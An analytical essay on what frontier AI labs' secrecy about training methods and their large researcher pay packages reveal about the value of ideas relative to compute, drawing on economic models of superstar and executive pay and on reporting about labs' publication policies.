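# What AI labs' secrecy and researcher pay show about the value of ideas

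## The argument from secrecy and pay, and the view it opposes

A company that wants a better AI model can buy more computing power or find ways to get more out of what it has. Frontier labs, the few companies that train models at or near the best available, do both. These labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, spend billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. They also keep many of their training methods secret and compete for a small number of researchers, with pay that in some cases exceeds what top athletes earn.

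People who study AI progress disagree about how much the methods matter. Some have long held that computing power determines the pace of progress and that insights are easy to come by, since many people have them and if one team misses an idea, another will soon find it. The labs' conduct seems hard to reconcile with that view, because if insights were easy to come by, labs would have little reason to hide them or to pay fortunes to the people who have them.

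Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made statements that support both sides. In early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much. But in March 2025 he warned that spies were probably after "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, which took the remark from a TechCrunch report. He was asking the US government for help against espionage at the time, so he had a reason to put the figure high.

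The two statements need not conflict, because "ideas matter" can mean at least three things. An idea may be worth a lot of money to one company. One more good idea may greatly improve models, given the computing power that labs already have (economists call this its marginal value). Or ideas may determine how fast the whole field advances. Someone can accept that ideas are worth a lot to a company without accepting that they determine the field's pace.

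### Compute, and four kinds of idea

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, measured in money or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute efficiency is the performance a lab gets per unit of compute, so a 2x gain means the same result for half the compute. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Amodei estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a model of a given quality roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after. He said labs' spending still grew something like tenfold a year over the same period, because cheaper intelligence made it worth buying more.

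An idea, in this debate, is any knowledge that yields a better model from the same compute. The word covers four rather different things.

A **public concept** can be stated in a sentence or a paper. One example is training a model to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that this works, so people could learn that much without inside information.

A **recipe** is the set of detailed settings, data mixtures and ordered steps that make a concept work at full scale. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, divides the work into the model's architecture and training objective, the text it first learns from, the later training that makes it a useful assistant, the engineering that keeps the chips in full use, and the design of what goes into the prompt. He thinks many labs give these jobs to semi-isolated teams, although the choices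 interact. For example, the best way to filter the text may depend on what the later training will try to bring out. A recipe might specify how much text to use in training for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. From its experiments for Llama 3, Meta estimated the best ratio at about 40 word-pieces per parameter, twice the figure in earlier published work.

**Know-how** is practical skill that people seldom write down, including knowledge of what failed. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Many changes that improve a small model don't improve a large one. A researcher who remembers which changes fail at scale can save a new employer the cost of testing them.

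**Research judgment** is the ability to choose which experiments to run when compute is scarce. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time, and a very good researcher gets insights from two of them while an exceptional one gets them from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they tend to arrive at the same two.

An algorithmic secret is a concept or recipe that a lab keeps from its rivals, as distinct from the trained model itself. Secrecy and pay are evidence of different things, because a lab can protect a recipe with access controls but can keep a researcher's judgment only by employing that researcher.

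### The view that insights are cheap

The best-known source for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods and then neural networks displaced systems built on specialists' knowledge of phonemes or edges. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. He argues that researchers plan as if their computing power will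 stay constant, but over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts, far more becomes available.

Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge of a domain into systems by hand, not against ideas in general. Search and learning are ideas too, and he wants more methods of that sort. He also grants that hand-built knowledge "always helps in the short term". A lab whose rivals release new models every few months has to compete in the short term, so it could accept Sutton's whole historical account and still keep secret a trick that the next generation of computers will make irrelevant.

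Amodei told Patel that his own hypothesis is basically the same as Sutton's, and he listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as it scales, and two more that concern numerical stability. Several of these are not compute, and much of a modern training recipe deals with data quality, objectives and stability. Sutton does not champion today's language models. Patel, who had interviewed him the year before, tentatively paraphrased him as objecting that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. If that is right, the field still lacks a major idea.

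After OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern put forward a bolder version of the view that insights are easy to come by. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he stressed how little was new in the model. Its architecture dated from 2018 and its training was about as simple as possible, yet it picked up new tasks from a few examples. Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to copy the result "relatively easily", he wrote, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas already existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

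This view is less hostile to ideas than it looks. Gwern describes OpenAI as betting on "an important truth which is a secret", namely that scaling works. The idea and the papers supporting it were public, and it stayed exclusive only because other people didn't believe it. He also warned against underestimating the tweaking and "special sauce" that a copy would take. When *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) judged that the hypothesis had held up, Google and Microsoft were building large language models too, so disbelief can hardly explain why one frontier lab now leads another.

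The most concrete case for cheap insights came from commenters on AI discussion forums in 2024. Meta had just released Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters, together with a detailed report on how it was made. The report described a plain transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, without the specialised sub-networks that some rivals used, and with conventional fine-tuning afterwards. Meta had trained it with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. From there the reasoning ran in three steps:

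- Llama contained no strong secret technique, since Meta had described its methods in print.
- It used about as much compute as the leading closed models, and it came out about as capable.
- So the leading labs had no strong secret technique either, and since they would have adopted any that existed elsewhere, nobody had one.

One participant doubted that the leading labs' hidden methods gave them more than a 2x advantage over published methods. Others in the same discussions questioned this. They said that Meta had revealed less about how it cleaned its data than about its architecture, and that labs might be keeping their best techniques in unreleased models. They also said that training on material resembling the tests can make models look more or less alike than they are.

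The 2x figure raises a further difficulty. A secret that halves the compute bill for a $200 million training run saves $100 million, which is Amodei's number. Rough parity between models limits how large the secrets can be, but they can still be valuable to the lab that has them.

The Llama argument is also dated. It concerned models that learned mostly by predicting text, and some commenters said at the time that reasoning models might change the conclusion. OpenAI released o1 soon afterwards, and labs have since put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning. As Patel remarked to Amodei, there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can no longer check a lab's results against a published curve as the commenters did in 2024.

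Sutskever has also moved, and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years of scaling had left the industry with more companies than ideas. To the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, he replied with a line he had seen online: "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" He has a stake in the answer, because his company can succeed only if ideas make up for a smaller budget. It had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. When asked how models might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

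### The argument from behaviour

His silence is a small instance of the conduct that the opposing argument starts from. Written out in full, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Frontier labs bear real costs to guard their methods and to hire particular researchers.
2. The labs are well informed about what those methods and researchers contribute.
3. The costs reflect the value of ideas and not something else.
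4. Therefore ideas are valuable to a lab.
5. What is valuable to a lab moves the pace of the whole field.
6. Therefore compute alone does not set the pace.

People seldom spell out all six. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, pairs athlete-sized pay packages with the statement that "talent is the new bottleneck in AI" but omits the steps between them.

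Public evidence on whether labs make real sacrifices to protect ideas and hire researchers includes DeepMind's embargo on some of its papers, lawsuits over trade secrets, security measures and Meta's reported $100 million offers. But a lab can lose almost nothing by leaving a detail out of a report, so the omission alone reveals little about what the detail is worth. Secrecy is better evidence when it loses the lab recruits or harms its reputation.

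The labs are plausibly well informed, since they see experiments that nobody outside does, but a bidding war doesn't prove it. Epoch AI acknowledges that labs may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Cases where people or techniques moved between labs offer a partial check, because they show whether the buyer got what it paid for.

The argument depends most on its third premise, that ideas and not something else explain the secrecy and pay. This premise also faces the most competing explanations. A lab may stay silent out of legal caution or for fear of misuse. It may pay a researcher for managing a team, or to keep that person away from a competitor. Epoch AI adds that in a market where one person's work reaches a billion users, a small edge in ability can produce an enormous gap in pay. Contracts and pay records help test the premise when they show exactly what a lab is paying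 for.

Even if the earlier steps of the argument hold, what is valuable to one lab may not be valuable to the whole field. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, where traders spend huge sums to execute a trade slightly faster, with almost no social benefit. Being first may be worth a fortune to a lab even when a rival would have had the same idea a month later. Statistical comparisons of models and the speed at which techniques spread are much more direct evidence on this question than salaries. Company budgets are evidence about the final conclusion, since they show how labs divide their money when they must choose between people and chips.

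Even a sound version of the argument would show only that compute alone does not set the pace of progress, which is less than the people who use it tend to want. Compute could still account for most of the progress. Sutskever, who thinks ideas are scarce, told Patel that research has several bottlenecks, and that in the 1990s people had good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they worked.

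### A decision that turns on the answer

For some researchers this is a practical question. AI safety research sometimes produces a finding that would also make models more capable. For example, a method for seeing what a model has learned may also show how to train it better. The researcher has to decide whether to publish the finding, and may reason that others would soon find it anyway.

The strength of that reasoning depends on how easily other teams could find the same insights. If another team would have found the result within three months, publication brings the gain in capability forward by three months at most, and by less if labs lack the compute to exploit it. If nobody would have found it for three years, the same paper brings the gain forward by much more. The argument from behaviour favours caution, since labs do not usually pay large sums for what they expect to get free within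 a few months. Secrecy also makes the effect of publication harder to estimate, because a leading lab may already have the finding in private. That lab would then learn nothing from the paper, while the labs behind it could use it to catch up.

AI researchers have published some ideas and withheld others. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, because he regarded it as a public good. By his account, that work had no commercial value for about four years, so it was not a hard case. Sutskever's refusal to discuss his idea is closer to a hard case, though his reason seems to have been competition rather than safety.

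Commenters on forums popular with safety researchers had the same dispute over GPT-3. One held that bigger models would have come without OpenAI, since hardware was getting cheaper and no company would overlook the profits for long. Another, relying on Gwern's description of OpenAI's rivals as complacent, thought that nobody else would have scaled up for years. Google and Microsoft did follow, but only after OpenAI had shown the result, so their following is consistent with both views.

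Gwern quotes a passage from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that bears on the partial secrecy of announcing a result but withholding the method. Wiener wrote that the only secret of the atomic bomb that might have been kept was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is about halfway to solving it. That holds best for a public concept. Where the difficulty lies in the recipe, or in know-how that took years of failed runs to acquire, others learn much less from the announcement, and a researcher can share the result with more confidence that it won't be copied within a month.

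## What prices and secrets can show in theory

A lab that offers a researcher $100 million is pricing what that person would add to the staff and chips it already has. That price can be far from the value of research as a whole. Adam Smith gave the standard illustration in *The Wealth of Nations*, which Tsang quotes in *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond "Paradox"*. Smith wrote that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Later economists solved the puzzle by asking what one more unit is worth. Someone with plenty of water won't pay much for another litre, though the same person would give up almost anything for the first few. Diamonds are so scarce that buyers will still pay a lot for one more.

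If labs had many more promising ideas than chips to try them on, one more idea would sell for little, even though no lab could have built a model without ideas. It would sell for much more if good ideas were scarce and chips plentiful. High pay for researchers could be a sign that good ideas are scarce, but it could also reflect how much compute a lab can apply each idea to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats both human labour and the compute for experiments as possible bottlenecks. Which of them holds research back depends on how easily a lab can replace one with the other.

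### One idea, two compute budgets

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make all of a lab's computing 1% more efficient. The idea saves about $10 million a year if the lab spends $1 billion a year on compute, and about $100 million if it spends $10 billion. So a lab whose compute budget grows from $1 billion to $10 billion can justify paying the same researcher ten times as much, even if the researcher's ideas are no better. Someone who looked only at the pay might conclude that ideas had become ten times as important to progress.

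A sensible lab would pay at most what this idea saves it, and competition determines how close to that limit it has to go. If one lab spends $10 billion and all the others spend $1 billion, the large lab has to offer only a little more than the $10 million that the idea would save each of the others. If a second lab also spends $10 billion, competition between the two can push pay up to nearly $100 million.

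Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in July 2025, when a podcast host asked him about Meta's reported $100 million offers. According to a machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said that a 1% or 5% efficiency gain in the company's inference stack, the systems that run finished models for customers, would be worth "an incredible amount of money", and that $100 million over four years was "actually pretty cheap" by comparison. He gave no figure for Anthropic's costs. The package comes to $25 million a year, so a researcher who delivers a 1% saving would cover it if the company spent at least $2.5 billion a year on running models, or $500 million if the saving were 5%.

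Mann's example concerns the cost of serving a model. Lowering that cost leaves the model itself unchanged, and it speeds up research only if the company gives the freed chips to its researchers. OpenAI seems to have found a much larger saving. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reports that secret internal optimisations cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by more than half. Halving the cost would save $500 million a year on a $1 billion annual bill and $5 billion on a $10 billion one. A lab would guard such a method closely even if it didn't improve the model's answers.

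Mann also compared the $100 million with the industry's capital spending, which he put at about $300 billion a year and roughly doubling annually. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto's business school, compared such pay with profits. He thought $100 million could be reasonable for a star researcher at a company like Meta, which made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024. These comparisons show that a company can afford the pay, but whether it gets the money back depends on how much the researcher's work gains the company.

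That gain may depend on the employer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called having "the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage, both for doing the work and for attracting the best people. If he is right, access to compute is part of the offer. A researcher might then accept less money from a lab with more compute, and their pay would understate what the lab gives up to hire them.

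### How a small edge becomes a large salary

So far the gain has been fixed at 1%, but in practice a lab choosing between people has to judge how much better one is than the next. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen showed how a small difference in ability can produce a huge gap in pay. Epoch AI, which applies his model to AI researchers, explains that this requires two conditions. One person's work must be able to reach a big market, which may consist of a few rich firms instead of millions of fans. Customers must also be unable to make up for lower quality with greater quantity, as two mediocre concerts don't add up to a superb one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Taylor Swift earned $65 million from Spotify in 2025, at $0.004 a stream, which comes to about 16 billion plays of songs she recorded once. A singer whom listeners like slightly less can lose most of them, because the better recording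 costs no more to play.

Like a recording, a training method can be reused widely with little extra effort, since a lab can apply it to every chip it owns. If Rosen's conditions hold for AI, a researcher who earns twenty times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better.

Economists disagree about how far Rosen's result extends. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) finds superstar effects in markets that lack the features Rosen relied on, but in those markets small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) says there is no agreement on how talent relates to success in the arts. In his own theory, audiences like to follow the artist everyone else follows, so one of several equally talented artists can become a star by luck. Similarly, an AI lab might pay a lot for a researcher whose fame attracts recruits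 and investors, even if it doesn't expect that researcher to have better ideas than the next candidate.

### What chief executives' pay reveals about their talent

Economists have better data on chief executives, whose pay large American companies have to publish. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), used these data in an assignment model, which describes who ends up working for whom. A company has one chief executive and can't get a brilliant one by combining several average ones. Pay is not necessarily proportional to skill under such conditions, as Autor tells his economics students in *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026).

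In the model, a firm of size S hires a manager of talent T, who adds S × C × T to the firm's value, where C is a constant. The same talent is therefore worth ten times as much at a firm ten times as large. As a result, the largest firm outbids the others for the best manager, the second-largest gets the second-best, and so on. Pay settles where no firm would gain by hiring a better manager, so the extra pay for a slightly better manager equals the extra value to the firm.

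To get numbers out of this, Gabaix and Landier needed to know how firm sizes and talent are spread. Among large firms, size is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth-largest is about a tenth the size of the largest. Nobody can observe talent directly, but the statistics of extreme values narrow down how it can vary near the top of a large population. With constants that fit the American data, the pay equation is

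pay = D × (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of the manager's own firm)^(1/3)

Here D is a constant that depends on how much talent matters and how it is spread, and the typical large firm is the 250th largest. In the equation, if one firm grows tenfold and the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay rises to about 2.2 times what it was. If all firms grow tenfold, every chief executive's pay rises tenfold.

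Gabaix and Landier used 2004 data to estimate how much the 250th-largest firm, worth $25 billion, would gain by replacing its chief executive for a year with the best one in the economy, at no extra salary. Its value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best executive earns 530% more than the $8.34 million paid to number 250, a difference of about $44 million. That difference far exceeds what the 250th firm would gain, but at a much larger firm the same small edge in talent is worth the money.

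They also give a simpler argument that does not depend on their equation. If the $25 billion firm decides against paying another $25 million for a better executive, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. Likewise, a lab that makes a researcher an offer must think the researcher is worth at least that much to it, and a rival that declines to match the offer must think the researcher is worth less than that to it.

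The 0.016% figure measures talent as the market perceives it. Boards judge executives by noisy signals such as past performance, and Gabaix and Landier think true ability varies more than perceived ability.

The model can explain the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 without any change in talent, because the market value of large companies also rose sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later tested the model in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* and found that firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, after which they rose by 19% and 22%. Pay moved in the same direction as firm value both times, as the model predicts, but it fell by much more than the model implies. The model fails for the decades before 1970, when American executives' pay hardly changed, and for Japan in the 1980s, when share prices rose sharply and pay did not. Gabaix and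 Landier suggest that companies in both cases may have promoted from within and seldom hired each other's executives. If so, the model works only where employers compete for the same people.

### From executives to researchers

Frontier labs compete for the same people, and Gabaix and Landier expected their method to extend to other markets for stars. They suggested measuring size by whatever the star's talent applies to, which for a researcher could be the compute budget. If a good researcher's contribution grows in proportion to compute, a tenfold increase in every lab's budget should raise pay tenfold, as in the earlier example, however talent is distributed.

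Their analysis of "contagion" may also carry over. If a tenth of firms decide to pay their executives twice as much as similar firms do, everyone's pay roughly doubles. To pay double, a firm has to bid as if it were about eleven times its actual size, and other firms have to raise their offers or settle for someone worse. But if a tenth of firms insist on paying half as much, pay falls by only 9%. One determined buyer, such as Meta in 2025, could therefore raise pay at labs whose opinion of their researchers hadn't changed.

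Gabaix and Landier's 0.016% figure does not apply to AI researchers, because it comes from executives' pay at hundreds of large companies. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI researchers. Differences in ability could be much larger in research, where one person may find something that others miss for years.

Labs also differ from the model in more basic ways. The model assumes hundreds of firms, none of which can move the market alone, but only a few labs can afford the largest offers. It also assumes that each firm has one chief executive, while a lab hires many researchers who share the same chips, so each new researcher leaves less compute for the rest. A researcher who changes labs may also bring a method that the new lab can copy within a week, which executives don't usually do. The new lab would then be paying partly for work that the old one had financed.

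### Worth to a lab and worth to the field

Even an accurate measure of what an idea is worth to its buyer can be a poor guide to how much it contributes to progress. The same 1% gain that is worth $100 million a year to a lab with a $10 billion budget amounts to less than three days of ordinary progress at the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei estimated. Cunningham and colleagues give a slower rate, with algorithmic progress cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 over seven years. At that rate, the gain amounts to about four days of progress.

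The same arithmetic shows how individual ideas can matter little while ideas as a whole matter a great deal. About 140 gains of 1% multiply to a fourfold improvement. Losing any one of them would make almost no difference, but losing all of them would leave the field with no algorithmic progress that year. A researcher's pay reflects a few of these ideas at most.

Competition for customers can widen the gap between what an idea earns a lab and what it adds to welfare. Suppose an idea makes one lab's coding assistant slightly better than a rival's, and customers who spend $2 billion a year switch. The first lab gains $2 billion in annual revenue, the rival loses the same amount, and programmers get a slightly better tool. The first lab would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the idea, although most of its gain is its rival's loss. Economists have noticed a similar gap in entertainment.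 *The Economics of Real Superstars*, a study of rock concerts, cites a 1998 paper by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot on why media stars earn more than they add to welfare.

An idea can also be worth much more to the field than to the company that had it. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built their own language models on it. Google could have collected only a fraction of the design's total value. Whether pay and secrecy exaggerate the importance of an idea may therefore depend on the idea. Pay is likely to exaggerate the importance of an idea that mostly wins customers from a rival, and to understate the importance of one that everyone soon uses.

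### Paying too much, and paying to keep someone from a rival

A bidding war has a further problem, which economists call the winner's curse. A researcher might be worth $50 million to any of five labs. None of them knows this, and their estimates are $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million. The estimates are right on average, but the lab that overestimates the most wins. In open bidding, it has to offer about $65 million before the last competitor drops out, so it loses about $15 million.

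Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for this, but to do so they need to know how uncertain their estimates are, and labs have had little time to learn how well their largest offers turn out. The example also leaves out differences between labs. A researcher may be worth more to the lab with the most compute, so the highest bid need not be a mistake. Still, the largest reported offer is probably the one most likely to overstate what the person is worth.

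A lab may also hire someone mainly to keep them from a rival. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an opinion piece on who sets the price of AI talent, the Chinese business writer 宁明亮 (2026) argues that buyers bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. The logic is sound, though the article's figures, which come mostly from companies' spending, deals and staff movements, don't show how labs arrive at their bids. Suppose a researcher would bring whichever of two labs employs them $30 million in new profit, plus $60 million in profit taken from the other lab. The lab that hires the researcher gains $90 million and the other loses $60 million, so each should be willing to pay up to $150 million for someone who adds only $30 million to the labs' combined profit.

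A lab would pay to keep a researcher from a rival only if the researcher was good at something, so the pay is still evidence that ideas or judgment are worth money to a lab. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of the whole field, which may even slow down if the person hired ends up with less to do. The same writer adds that the premium depends on the industry's current bottleneck. If the shortage moves from training methods to something like electricity, the researcher's pay will fall even though the researcher is as capable as before.

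### Secrecy as evidence

Secrets seldom have a price, so an outsider has to infer their value from how a lab behaves. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the lab's unpublished methods would noticeably improve a rival's models, divided by its probability if rivals already know nearly everything the lab knows.

A lab's decision to leave its training recipe out of a technical report is weak evidence that its methods are valuable. A lab with valuable methods would almost certainly leave the recipe out, but so would most labs without them. A full report takes staff time, details about data may invite lawsuits, and the lab can't be sure what its rivals have already worked out. It may also not want investors to learn that it has nothing special. Suppose the probability of omission is 95% for a lab with valuable methods and 90% for a lab without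 them. The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the probability that the lab has valuable methods at just over 51%.

Secrecy is stronger evidence of valuable methods when a lab gives something up to maintain it. For example, a lab might forbid its scientists to publish, and keep the rule after several good candidates turn down jobs because of it. A lab with little to protect would have a strong reason to drop the rule. If the probability of keeping it is 60% for a lab with valuable methods and 20% for a lab without them, the likelihood ratio is 3, and even odds that the lab has valuable methods become a probability of 75%.

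These percentages are only illustrative, and the second update shrinks if the rule has other explanations. A lab with no valuable methods might still keep the rule because its lawyers worry about copyright claims or its safety staff worry about misuse, so the 20% might have to rise to 45%. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 1.33 and the final probability to 57%. Several labs with the same rule also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because labs copy each other's policies.

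Costly secrecy is also better evidence that a lab has a secret than that the secret is large. If a publication ban costs a lab $20 million a year in lost recruits and extra pay, the lab presumably thinks the ban protects at least that much. An efficiency gain of 0.2% would be worth that much to a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, while a lab that spends $1 billion would need a gain of 2%. As budgets grow, labs have reason to protect smaller improvements at the same cost, so a rise in secrecy need not mean that their ideas are getting better.

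### How long a secret keeps its value

A secret gives a lab an advantage only until its rivals find the same thing or something equally good. After that, the lab's compute bill is still lower, but so are its competitors' bills, and competition tends to pass the saving on to customers. If one rival has a 10% chance of finding the method each month, the secret lasts ten months on average. If four rivals each have that chance independently, the average falls to about three months. The first rival to find it will probably keep quiet too, so outsiders may still believe that only one lab has the secret.

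How long methods stay exclusive is an empirical question, but even a short lead can be worth protecting. A method that cuts a $10 billion annual compute bill by 10% saves about $250 million in three months. Labs could therefore guard their methods closely even if the cheap-insights view were right and other labs obtained every insight within three months.

If rivals rediscover a researcher's inside knowledge within six months, that knowledge can justify only a small part of a four-year pay package. Unless the contract pays most of the money at the start, the lab must be paying mainly for ideas the researcher has not had yet, or to keep those ideas from a rival.

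## What labs have stopped publishing, and why

AI companies used to publish work that they would now keep to themselves. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, explained how to build and train one in enough detail for others to repeat the work. It gave the number of layers, the width of each component, the optimiser's settings and the formula for changing the learning rate during training. For translation into German, the researchers used a standard public dataset of about 4.5 million sentence pairs. They also reported that two ways of encoding each word's position in a sentence gave nearly identical results. A footnote listed what each of the eight authors had contributed.

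The larger of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) took three and a half days to train on a single machine with eight chips, so a university group could check the results. Its training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, took about 1.7 million times as many. Only a few companies can fully use a training recipe for a model that large, and most of them compete with each other. This growth in computation alone would make labs more secretive, even if their ideas were no better than in 2017.

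OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of the architecture, the hardware, the amount of compute, how it built the training dataset, and the training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of such models.

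Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI withheld details mainly because it did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. So at least one senior person at OpenAI believed the details would help a competitor.

The most helpful details may not have been ideas. The training method is an idea, but the size of the model and the amount of compute are facts about how much OpenAI spent. If computing power determines how fast AI progresses, a rival would most want those figures, since it could use them to work out how much to spend for a similar result. Someone who thinks insights are easy to come by could therefore accept Sutskever's explanation without changing their mind.

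OpenAI also announced that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute, but it withheld the method. Other labs learned that such forecasts were possible, which is about half of what they needed to know, by Wiener's reasoning about the atomic bomb. They still had to work out how to make them.

### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind kept its reputation for open research for longer. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish studies about AI. The report drew on seven current and former research scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to persuade several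 staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. Seven people are a small share of the lab's scientists, and those who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. But DeepMind did not deny the embargo in the reply Nolan reports.

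The length of DeepMind's six-month embargo suggests that the ideas it covers are valuable but don't stay exclusive for long. In the earlier example, each rival had a 10% chance per month of finding a secret method. The secret has about a 53% chance of lasting six months with one such rival, but only about an 8% chance with four. If DeepMind's managers expect something like the second case, a six-month delay preserves nearly all of the advantage, and the scientists still get their paper. A lab that expected its methods to stay exclusive for years would have more reason to ban the papers outright. The ideas in the papers that DeepMind blocks altogether may therefore be different.

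### What labs disclose in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish documents called system cards or model cards with their major models. These mainly cover what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. They tend to describe the training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text generated by other models, and they leave out most details of how the model was built. Google has sometimes included the general type of architecture and the kind of chip it used. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has released the trained parameters of some older Grok models but little about how it trained them.

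Meta has changed course most visibly. It published a lot about Llama 3, but in April 2026 it replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark, a closed model. It did release an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

A lab can release a model's parameters without publishing how it trained the model. Anyone who downloads the parameters can see the model's size and architecture and adapt it for their own purposes. They can't see which text the lab discarded, in what order it trained the model on the rest, or which experiments failed. The lab can therefore give away a very useful product while keeping much of its know-how. A lab that withholds a model's parameters may be trying to protect revenue from the product more than an idea.

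### Four motives for silence

A lab may hold back a paper because it would teach rivals a method, help people misuse AI, expose the lab to copyright claims, or make the lab look bad. Only the first reason is clear evidence that the lab thinks its ideas are valuable.

People who spoke to the Financial Times described at least two of these motives. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that revealed innovations competitors could exploit, or that showed that Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared badly with others. Sherwood News reported in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that the lab also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

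DeepMind would have a reason to block a study that finds Gemini weaker than a competitor even if the study contained no method worth copying. A six-month delay would also help, because Google might have replaced the weaker model by the time the study appeared. Research on OpenAI's weaknesses doesn't reveal Google's training methods, but publishing it might help OpenAI fix those weaknesses or provoke it into publishing something similar about Google. The published accounts don't break down the delayed papers by motive, so outsiders can't tell how many were delayed to protect methods.

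Copyright may also explain why labs say little about their training data. Writers, publishers and other rights holders have sued AI companies over the text they train on, and a detailed list of sources could become evidence in court. Vaswani and colleagues took little legal risk by naming a standard research dataset. But good data also makes models better, so a lab may keep its sources secret for both legal and competitive reasons.

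The details a lab leaves out may help distinguish the two motives. Fear of copyright claims explains why a lab wouldn't list the books and websites it used. It explains less well why a lab wouldn't describe how it removes duplicates or decides what share of the text should be computer code, since it could do so without naming sources. Silence about these steps is somewhat better evidence that the lab is protecting its methods.

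The safety motive is harder to classify. If a lab withholds details of how its model can help someone make a dangerous virus, that is not evidence of the value of training methods. But if it withholds a training method because other people could use it to build dangerous models, it must think the method would make a real difference to what they can build. This bears more directly on the pace of the whole field than a wish to protect profits does. However, a lab can easily give safety as its reason, and safety sounds better than competition. Sutskever's ranking of the two reasons is more credible because he put competition, the less flattering one, first.

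### How other industries protect inventions

Economists have done two large surveys of industrial research managers, and both suggest that companies normally keep inventions secret. This makes AI labs' secrecy less striking.

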